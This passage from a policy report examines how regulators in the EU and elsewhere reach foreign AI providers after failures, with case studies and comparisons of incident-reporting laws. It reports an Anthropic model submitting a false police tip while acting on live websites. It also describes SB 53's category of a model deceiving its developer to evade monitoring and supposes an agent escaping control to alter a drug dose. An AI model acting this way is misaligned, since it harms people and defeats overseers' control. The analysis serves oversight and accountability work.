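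| Eurostar | Outside researchers | 26 days to reach the head of security | Eurostar, which fixed the flaws but denied any risk to data |
| Deloitte Australia | An academic | Weeks from the first complaint to a corrected report | Deloitte, which apologised and refunded over A$97,000 |
| CrowdStrike and Delta | Customers whose computers crashed | 78 minutes to withdraw the update; five days of cancellations at Delta | Delta towards its passengers; undecided between the companies |

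In the first four cases, someone outside the companies reported the problem. How quickly the companies responded depended mainly on whether the warning reached a person who could change the software. Paradox.ai disabled the password the same evening even though it had no public address for reports, while Eurostar lost the warnings despite having a formal procedure. A published address is still worth having, but someone has to read the messages, especially when a contractor takes over the inbox.

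Compensation was slower than repair, and the dispute over blame delayed it. Air Canada could have paid Moffatt in early 2023 and then claimed the money from a supplier, if there was one. The Department of Transportation's approach to Delta follows this order. Paying first is better for the people harmed, because they do not have to wait for two companies to finish a lawsuit, but it is harsh on a small deployer that cannot recover the money afterwards.

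None of the four AI cases tested a model provider's responsibility. Air Canada's chatbot may not have contained a modern model, Paradox.ai's failure came from a password and a missing access check, and Eurostar could correct its own software. Only Deloitte's errors came from what a model wrote, and a careful reader could have caught them. The cases are therefore little guide to how a court or regulator would treat the US company in the Lyon example.

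Famous cases are not a representative sample either. These cases became public because a customer refused to give up, a researcher published an account or a journalist asked questions. The failures were also easy to explain to newspaper readers. Private settlements leave no ruling to study, and Sookman told National Magazine that nobody outside the dispute knows whether Air Canada tried to settle with Moffatt. Failures that nobody notices are missing, and faults that a supplier and a customer find and fix together would rarely make the news, so the prominence of outsiders in the table may partly reflect how cases become known.

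## What can a local authority do when the provider is abroad?

A local authority can usually keep a foreign AI product off its market, but it has much less power to make the provider explain or repair a fault. The AI Act addresses this by requiring many foreign companies to appoint someone in the EU whom authorities can contact, and by giving the AI Office powers over the companies that make the models.

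Suppose the firm behind the CV tool is in Toronto rather than Munich and still sells to the agency in Lyon. The French authority now has to deal with two foreign companies, the firm in Toronto as system provider and the US company as model provider.

### The authorised representative

Before the Toronto firm offers its tool in the EU, Article 22 requires it to appoint an authorised representative there by written mandate. Article 54 requires the same of the US company for its model, but exempts open-source models without systemic risk. Friedl (2025) notes that many EU laws require such a representative, including the GDPR and the rules on medical devices. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, someone in the EU should always be able to give authorities the information they need about an AI system's compliance.

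European Commission's *Article 22* sets out what the Toronto firm's representative must have the power to do:

- check that the firm has written the technical documentation and completed its conformity assessment;
- keep the documents and the firm's contact details available to authorities for 10 years;
- give an authority, on a reasoned request, the information needed to show compliance, including any logs the firm controls;
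- cooperate, on a reasoned request, in whatever the authority does to reduce the system's risks.

The US company's representative has similar tasks. The representative must also cooperate when the authority is concerned about a product that another company built on the model, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The French authority could therefore write to the representative about the CV tool, even though the US company did not make it.

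In an emergency, however, the representative can mostly just receive requests and hand over documents. Neither article requires it to employ engineers, have access to the model or be able to switch anything off, and neither sets a deadline for answering. If the French authority asked a representative in Dublin for the tool's technical file, it might get the file the same afternoon, but if it asked for the earlier version of the model, the representative could only forward the request to North America and wait. The representative also has no duty to warn the agency or the applicants.

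An authority can lose the provider's representative when it needs one most. The representative must end its mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the authorities why. This gives the authority a useful warning from someone who has seen the documents, but it also removes the person who was supposed to answer the authority's questions. A provider that loses its representative this way may be slow to find another.

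If the Toronto firm never appointed anyone, the French authority could treat that as a formal breach. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, it would first give the firm time to correct the problem and could then restrict the tool or take it off the market. The incentive to comply is fairly strong for a company that earns money in the EU but weak for one that does not care whether it stays.

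According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*, the duty to appoint a representative for a recruitment tool starts on 2 December 2027. The equivalent duty for models has applied since August 2025. If the tool failed today, the French authority could contact the US company's representative, but the Toronto firm would not yet need one.

### What the French authority can do alone

The French authority can act on its own against the agency, which is in Lyon. It also supervises the Toronto firm's tool on the French market. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 79 of the Act lets the authority give the firm at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a tool that breaks the rules. If the firm does nothing, the authority can ban the tool in France and must tell the Commission and the other member states.

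A ban is easier to enforce when the product has local customers. French recruitment agencies would stop paying for a banned tool because the authority could fine them for using it. If individuals use a website for free, the authority may have to act through other companies. The EU's general market surveillance regulation allows authorities to require internet companies to restrict access to a site when nothing else would remove a serious risk.

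The authority can do all of this without learning why the scores changed. It can end the harm in France and still not know whether the same model is harming applicants through a different tool.

### When the AI Office takes over

Article 75(1) removes some AI systems from the jurisdiction of national authorities. These are mainly systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems that run on a model from the same corporate group, such as the US company's own chatbot.

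If the Lyon agency used that chatbot to rank applicants, the AI Office would supervise the US company, but the French authority would still supervise the agency. According to the text published by the European Commission, the AI Office's exclusive authority covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. So if the US company's French subsidiary used the chatbot to hire its own staff, the AI Office would supervise the subsidiary too.

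| What the agency in Lyon uses | Who supervises the system provider? | Who supervises the agency? | Who supervises the model provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Toronto firm's tool, built on the US company's model | National authorities | French authority | AI Office |
| The US company's own chatbot | AI Office | French authority | AI Office |

In the second case, the French authority cannot order the US company to change the chatbot, but Article 75(2a), added in July 2026, lets it ask the AI Office to look into the matter. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and the rules it thinks the company broke, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. It must send the request through France's single point of contact for the AI Act.

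The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why, but it does not have to fix anything in that time. If the French authority sent its request on 20 March 2028, it might not learn until 20 July whether there would be an investigation. Until then, its best option would be to make the agency stop using the chatbot. That would protect applicants in Lyon, but not people whose employers hadn't noticed the problem.

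The AI Office has up to four months to answer the request but could do so in a day, and the Act requires it to take "utmost account" of the request. There is a reasonable case for central supervision, since 27 authorities giving a chatbot company different orders would be worse for everyone. But the Act could have set a much shorter limit for cases where people are still being harmed, as it does for reports of serious incidents.

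### What the AI Office can demand from a system provider

Article 75a (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), also new in July 2026, gives the AI Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority and some extra ones. The AI Office can order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain how the system works. It can also inspect premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside experts.

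The AI Office can also order a company to keep all the data and documents needed for an investigation. This may be the most useful power in the Lyon case, where the supplier's logs could disappear after 30 days. The AI Office may use its powers before it opens a formal investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint, so it does not have to wait for the outcome of the French request. An official who read the request on 20 March could that same day order the US company to preserve the logs and the old model version.

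The AI Office can request information in two ways. A company may decline to answer a "simple request", but if it answers, it must not mislead. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, it can fine the company for incomplete answers as well as misleading ones. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the AI Office can also impose repeated penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

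AI Office inspectors may enter only premises in the EU. The Act counts an authorised representative as an operator, so they could plausibly visit the representative's office, but would find documents there, not the servers or engineers. If a company's staff are all in California, the AI Office would have to rely on remote inspections, orders and fines.

Anyone with a complaint about a system in this group can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. A rejected applicant could therefore complain to the Commission about the US company's chatbot, but would have to complain to a national authority about the Toronto firm's tool. The applicant is unlikely to know which company's product the agency used.

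### Restricting, withdrawing and fining models

The powers described so far concern AI systems, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive authority over the models themselves, which it exercises through the AI Office. A national authority may ask the Commission to act where this is necessary and proportionate for its own work. Article 88 sets no deadline for an answer, so even the four-month limit would not apply if the French authority wanted action against the model underlying the Toronto firm's tool. The French authority could separately ask for information about the model under Article 75(3), with the 30-day limit.

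Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a model provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls each of these a "request", but if the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines for breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access to a model for an evaluation. Before fining a provider, the Commission must tell it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

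EU regulators cannot shut down a model themselves, so they depend on the company to recall it. Companies with large European revenues will usually prefer to comply, but a small foreign developer with no European revenue may not. If the model is open-weight, even a willing developer could take down only its own copy.

The Commission is also unlikely to use its strongest powers for a failure like the one in Lyon. Before it can require a company to reduce a risk, its evaluation must raise a serious concern about a systemic risk at EU level. The article requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", but withdrawing a model would also disable every other European product that runs on it, including many that work well. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of recalls "in extreme cases" when journalists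 asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September. Lower scores for some applicants in one company's tool are very unlikely to count as an extreme case.

The Toronto firm can also start a case through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), where firms that build on a model can report its provider for breaking Articles 53 to 55. These articles cover documentation and, for models with systemic risk, incident reports, but not the written agreement under Article 25(4). The firm therefore could not use the channel merely because the US company refused to help with an investigation. It also cannot complain anonymously. PPC Land points out that the accused company can get access to the file, so a small firm would be complaining openly about a supplier it cannot easily replace.

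### How the AI Office has used its powers so far

The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogue with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where that is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The AI Office nevertheless used its new powers quickly. On 24 August 2026 it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm has seen the requests because it is the authorised representative of several providers. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies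 received requests, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The AI Office sent formal requests about OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents because it found the documents both companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers who doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents point to its exemption for research and testing.

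As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or asked one to withdraw a model. It has shown that it can get foreign companies to answer letters, but its ability to make them change a model within days is untested. The best evidence on speed comes from cases under other laws.

### Italy and DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected, where it came from, on what legal basis they used it and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer.

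The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation.

The companies' legal argument was weak, because the GDPR covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. But the Garante's order was against firms in Hangzhou and Beijing that denied its authority. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which prevented new downloads but did not by itself disable the website or copies already on people's phones.

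In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China. DeepSeek had not complied when asked, so the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it. When a provider ignores a regulator, the most practical way to enforce the law can be through large companies with offices in the EU.

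Within a year of denying that it was subject to Italian law, DeepSeek was negotiating with Italy's competition regulator. The regulator had opened a case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it could invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. The two cases concerned different laws and very different demands, since adding a warning costs a company far less than reorganising where it keeps its data.

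DeepSeek also ran the service itself. If a company in Milan had built a chatbot on DeepSeek's open weights and run it on its own servers, no data would have gone to China and the Garante's order would not have affected the chatbot. The Garante could have questioned the Milan company, which could not have claimed that Italian law did not apply to it. But the company would have known much less than DeepSeek about how the model was trained.

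### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered images in public replies, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI developed Grok and owned X, so one corporate group controlled the model, the chatbot and the platform where the images appeared.

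Authorities reacted within days, and made different demands:

- 2 January 2026: India's government gives X 72 hours to remove unlawful content and report on what it has done.
- 5 January: Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, urgently contacts X. It opens a formal investigation a week later.
- 8 January: the European Commission orders X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026.
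- 10 and 11 January: Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok. The Philippines follows a few days later.
- 26 January: the Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers, who could still make such images. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block the creation of such images where they were illegal.

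The main change came about three weeks after the images began to spread and four days after the first national block. So many parties were applying pressure at once that nobody can say which demand worked. The three Asian countries restored access within about three weeks of blocking it, after the company gave assurances. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people even when told they had not consented. Regulators who lift a block therefore need some way to test the repair themselves.

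A national block is quick and does not require the provider's consent, but it is blunt. Indonesia's block cut people there off from all of Grok because of one feature, while people elsewhere could still use that feature on photographs of Indonesians. The Commission's order to keep documents protected evidence but did not stop any images. The AI Office can now protect evidence for other AI systems under Article 75a.

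The EU has since closed one gap in the law. The AI Act now bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the same thing happened on X today, the AI Office would be responsible for enforcing the ban, both because Grok's provider also made the underlying model and because X is a very large online platform.

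If people had instead made the same pictures with a Jakarta photo-editing app that used a US company's image model through an API, the Indonesian authorities could have summoned the app's managers, and the app could have blocked such requests that evening without waiting for the US company. The response in Indonesia might well have been faster, but the US company could have gone on supplying the unchanged model to apps in Manila and Paris, where the authorities would have had to discover the problem separately. Grok's fault was at least visible to everyone, because it appeared on a single public network under a single name.

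### OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

Sometimes the provider has information that a local authority needs but doesn't know exists. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at the local secondary school.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting. Its automated systems had flagged conversations about gun violence, and employees who reviewed them discussed whether to tell the Canadian police. The company decided not to because it judged that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police only after the shooting. The Wall Street Journal made the internal discussion public on 20 February.

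Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. On 26 February the company told him that it had made its criteria for contacting police more flexible and would set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, after discovering that the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI said it would have reported the first account under the new criteria.

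The earlier decision is easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. Many people write about violence to a chatbot without intending any, and a company that reported all of them would send the police to many innocent people and make the serious cases harder to find. Nobody can know whether a warning in June would have prevented an attack the following February. But the case shows that a company in San Francisco set the threshold for warning the Canadian police, and that Canadian officials had no opportunity to disagree with it until eight people had died. OpenAI changed the threshold within a week of the press report, so the eight months without a warning had little to do with technical difficulty.

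As with Grok, the model provider also ran the service, so it could see the conversations and ban the account. If the user had instead been talking to a counselling chatbot that a Vancouver company had built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI would have seen messages arriving under the company's account, perhaps with no way to tell who wrote them. It could have suspended the company's access, which would have cut off everyone using the chatbot, but it could not have banned just one user. If the company had bought the model through a reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI might have seen no messages at all.

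The Vancouver company would have been better placed to act, because it might have known the user's name and address and would have known which police force to call. But a small company is less likely to have staff who review flagged conversations, and it and OpenAI might each assume that the other was already watching for threats. A contract between them would need to settle who reviews flagged conversations and who calls the police.

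### The false tip in Philadelphia

People outside the supply chain can wait a long time to hear of a failure even when only one company is involved. In July 2026, during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. No customer, system provider or reseller was there to pass the news along.

The website marked the tip as spam, and the tip seems to have done little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. On 9 October, Anthropic publicly disclosed the incident and other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

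Most of the information needed to find the mistake was in Anthropic's records. The police had only a message that looked like any other false tip, and no reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it. A rejected applicant in Lyon is in much the same position, with a polite refusal from a recruitment agency and at least three companies between them and the cause.

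## How do laws outside the EU divide the duty?

Laws outside the EU assign the duty to different parties. California and New York require the model's developer to report serious failures. China holds the company that offers the service to the public responsible, regardless of who made the model. Vietnam gives each party its own task after an incident. South Korea requires precautions from several parties but sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident.

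### California

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the figure the EU uses for models with systemic risk. A firm that only builds products on such a model has no duties under the law.

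A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer or user loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
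- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists major property damage among the results of losing control that a developer must report, but the provision itself mentions only death and bodily injury.

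The biased scores in Lyon fit none of the four kinds, even if the US company's model is large enough to count. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face may not fit any of them either. Nobody was reported injured, so it probably qualifies only if the models deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth kind describes.

SB 53 does not require a developer to warn its customers, in California or abroad. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" within 24 hours. That wording is not limited to American authorities, so if the danger were in Lyon, the French police might be the right recipient. But the provision also refers to what other law requires, and it is unclear whether California could require a developer to notify French authorities.

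The Munich firm would learn little from the reports, because the law exempts them from public-records requests and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information, once a year from January 2027. The firm could report an incident itself, since the office must accept reports from the public, but the office is required to review only reports from developers.

The law's reporting requirement may be more useful to the firm. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a report that covers the model's intended uses and gives people a way to contact the company. A small update like the one in Lyon might not count as a substantial modification, but the firm would at least know how to reach the developer.

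Only large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, face fines under SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers then agreed to bring the act closer to California's law, and Hochul signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one, so descriptions of the 2025 version are no longer reliable.

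New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports from developers and the public. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White.

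The RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act can therefore apply to a developer in San Francisco or Beijing that makes a model available there. SB 53 has no comparable clause, so courts will have to decide how far it applies to foreign developers.

New York's incident reports also go to the state, and the act does not appear to require developers to warn the companies that use their models. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, the act gives private parties no right of action, so those companies cannot sue under it if a developer fails to report. Enforcement falls to the state's attorney general and the Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as having broad powers to make and enforce rules.

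Both states chose to watch a few large companies for rare disasters. This is reasonable for a state emergency office, which could do little with thousands of complaints about recruitment software. But a developer can comply with both laws without telling any customer about a fault.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, define the provider as whoever uses generative AI to offer a service, including through an API. A company in Shanghai that offers the public a chatbot is therefore the provider even if another company made the model. It bears the responsibility of a producer of online content, so it cannot answer a regulator by blaming its supplier.

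When the provider finds illegal content, it must promptly stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the problem by retraining the model or by other means, and report to the authorities. The measures don't specify how many days the provider has. They are also written as if the provider can have the model retrained, which a small company using an API may be unable to do.

Since 2024, a separate rule from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required generative AI services to display the name and registration number of the registered model they use. This helps users see who supplies the underlying model. If the recruiter in Lyon had such a notice, the complaint could name the model as well as the tool.

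The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A CV tool that a recruitment agency uses internally is probably outside them, although their general ban on discrimination would otherwise fit the tool's fault. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can ask other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Blocking protects people in China but does not get the foreign model repaired.

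China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, have much shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours, to the regulator's provincial office. The thresholds include a leak of more than 1 million people's personal data and direct losses above 5 million yuan, so a few hundred unfair rejections would fall far below them. The rules cover incidents caused by software defects as well as attacks, which makes them wider in one respect than the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

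Under the incident rules, operators must also use contracts or similar means to require their security and IT maintenance providers to report incidents to them promptly and help with the official report. The deadline applies to the operator. The rules do not clearly cover a company that only supplies a model.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's English translation, divides the parties much as the EU does but gives the model's maker a separate role. It defines a "developer" as anyone who builds or trains all or part of a model and directly controls its methods, data or parameters. If the Munich firm sold its tool to an agency in Hanoi, the US company would be the developer, the firm the provider and the agency the deployer.

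After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority at the same time. Deployers and users must record the incident, promptly report it and cooperate in the repair. The authority can also order a suspension or recall. Article 28 requires the companies involved in an inspection to hand over logs, technical files and training data when needed to find a cause or decide who is liable.

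This law comes closer than the others to matching each party's duty to what it can do. Its main weakness is that Article 12 does not say who must tell the developer. The agency in Hanoi could notify the authority and the Munich firm could suspend its tool without either contacting the US company.

Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, adds the deadlines. The preliminary report is due within 72 hours of confirming an emergency or a loss of control, and within five working days for other serious incidents, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. A report on the remedy is due within 15 days. Companies must confirm an incident once they have enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation, and reporting it does not count as admitting fault.

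Law firms disagree about who must file the report in Vietnam. Viet An Law says the provider must file it, and the deployer only if nobody can reach the provider. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) states that providers and deployers must both report. The two readings may be partly compatible if the deployer sends a quick notice under Article 12 and the provider files the formal report. Neither firm mentions a deadline for the US developer, which may therefore have a duty to notify but no fixed time limit.

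The law and the decree also seem to define a serious incident differently. The law includes events that pose a risk of significant harm, while the decree, according to Viet An Law's summary, lists only harm that has occurred. So a company that found the bias before anyone lost an interview might have to report it under the law but not under the decree.

Vietnam's reporting duty applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. This matters because only systems on an official list count as high-risk (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The list, in force since 15 August 2026, covers education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, transport and the courts (Thuy Dung, *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). A CV tool is therefore unlikely to be high-risk in Hanoi, though it would be in Lyon.

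As a result, the Munich firm would probably not need the contact point in Vietnam that Article 14 requires of foreign providers of high-risk systems. The applicants also could not rely on Article 29, under which the deployer of a high-risk system compensates the injured person and then claims the money back from the provider or developer.

Companies are supposed to file reports through a national portal. In early June 2026, Tilleke & Gibbins found that the portal had not opened and that nobody had announced another formal way to submit documents. Systems in use before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

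### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Article 2(7) divides AI businesses into those that develop AI and those that use a developer's AI to offer products or services. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, translates the second group as "AI deployers". This is confusing because EU law treats these companies as system providers. The Munich firm would be in this group if it sold its tool in Seoul, while an employer using the tool would probably be only a user.

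South Korea's act sets separate duties for "high-performance" AI (Article 32) and "high-impact" AI (Articles 33 to 35), according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and a system can fall under both. High-performance systems are those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). High-impact AI includes AI used for recruitment and loan screening.

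The Munich firm would therefore have to take precautions with its tool in South Korea, and the US company might have to do the same with its model. The act also requires developers of high-performance AI to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but it sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident to the ministry.

The act reaches AI systems abroad if they affect Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign company without an office there may have to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of three thresholds, according to the US government's International Trade Administration:

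- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company may also need a representative if it has been fined for ignoring a ministry order to suspend a service or correct a fault. The US company would probably meet a threshold, but a small firm in Munich probably would not. The EU requires a representative from a foreign provider of a high-risk system whatever its size. South Korea spares small companies that expense, but its ministry has to write to them abroad. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is unlikely to deter a company with $662 million in revenue.

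### The laws compared

| Law | Who must act first? | What triggers the duty? | Deadline and recipient | Reach over foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | No clause on territory |
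| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| China, generative AI measures (since 15 August 2023) | Company offering the service | Illegal content | Promptly, to the authorities | Services for the public in mainland China |
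| China, cybersecurity incident rules (since 1 November 2025) | Network operator | Incident above set thresholds | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others, to the provincial regulator | Networks and online services operated in mainland China |
| Vietnam, AI law (since 1 March 2026) | Developer and provider repair and notify; deployer and user record and notify | Serious incident | 72 hours or 5 working days, through the national portal | Foreign organisations taking part in AI activities in Vietnam |
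| South Korea, AI Basic Act (since 22 January 2026) | Developer and system provider take precautions | No separate trigger for incidents | No incident deadline; safety results go to the Ministry of Science and ICT | Systems that affect Korean users or the Korean market |

### One model under two laws

Suppose that in March 2028 the agency in Hanoi uses the same tool as the agency in Lyon, and that the US company developed the model in California using more than 10²⁶ operations. On Monday 13 March, the Munich firm confirms that the tool has also marked down applicants in Hanoi because of their names.

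California's law requires no report, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not escaped anyone's control. Vietnam's law probably requires one if the rejections amount to a serious infringement of the applicants' rights. The Munich firm would then have five working days, until Monday 20 March, to send a preliminary report. The US company, as the model's developer, might also have to notify Vietnam, depending on whether selling a model to a German firm counts as taking part in AI activities in Vietnam. The law does not settle this.

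If the recruitment tool were used in Seoul instead of Hanoi, neither California nor South Korea would require an incident report. Only Vietnam would set a deadline for reporting the failure, even though it does not list recruitment as high-risk and South Korea treats it as high-impact.

A different failure of the same model could require reports in two countries. Suppose a hospital in Da Nang uses an AI agent that a local software firm built on the model. The agent evades its operators' control and changes a drug dose, and a patient dies. The software firm confirms this at 09:00 on a Monday, so its report to the Vietnamese authority is due by 09:00 on Thursday. It tells the US company on Friday. If the company first learns of the incident then, it has 15 days to report to California, because the definition covers a loss of control that causes a death and contains no limit on where the death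 occurs. If the model is also available in New York, the company has 72 hours to report there as well.

If the model had simply recommended the wrong dose and the patient had died after a nurse followed the advice, California's law would not require a report, but Vietnam's deadline would still apply. A developer that heard only about incidents reportable in California could therefore miss this more ordinary failure, which may be more likely to recur at other hospitals.

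### Can one authority use another's report?

In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, only some of them compulsory, include the harm, the people affected, the AI system and the setting in which it was used. Countries can choose whether to adopt the framework and can adapt it to their own laws.

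A common form would make foreign incident reports easier to understand. The only details California's reporting system has to request are the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. An official in Hanoi who received such a report might not learn which version of the model had failed or which products contained it. If California and Vietnam both used the OECD's criteria, the official could more easily match the report with one from a local hospital.

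But the framework does not give authorities a right to see each other's reports. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not mention foreign authorities. Vietnam's law encourages international cooperation on data in general terms but does not set up an exchange of incident reports. The framework also does not change what triggers a report in each country, so it cannot help when the first country never required one, as in the Hanoi recruitment case, where California would have no report to send.

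## What do contracts and liability law add?

In their standard contracts, model providers usually promise customers some warning before withdrawing a model, but little help when a model fails. Liability law offers much more to people who suffer physical harm. A new EU directive lets them claim against software makers, including foreign ones, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it does not help the rejected applicants in Lyon.

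### Notice of changes and incidents

A small software firm usually accepts a model provider's terms by ticking a box. Anthropic's undated *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no promise to tell customers when a model changes or an incident occurs. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 promised an email only if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same five-day rule from a newer version that took effect on 1 January 2026. The update in the Lyon example would probably not trigger an email, because the model could still do everything it did before.

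The French company Mistral AI goes further in its *Additional Terms* (2025), dated 28 November, which require a customer to report a serious incident to the company within 48 hours so that Mistral can make its own report on models with systemic risk. This clause adds a duty that the AI Act does not contain. If the firm had built its tool on a Mistral model with systemic risk, it would have had to notify Mistral by 10 March 2028, two days after the agency told it of the discrimination.

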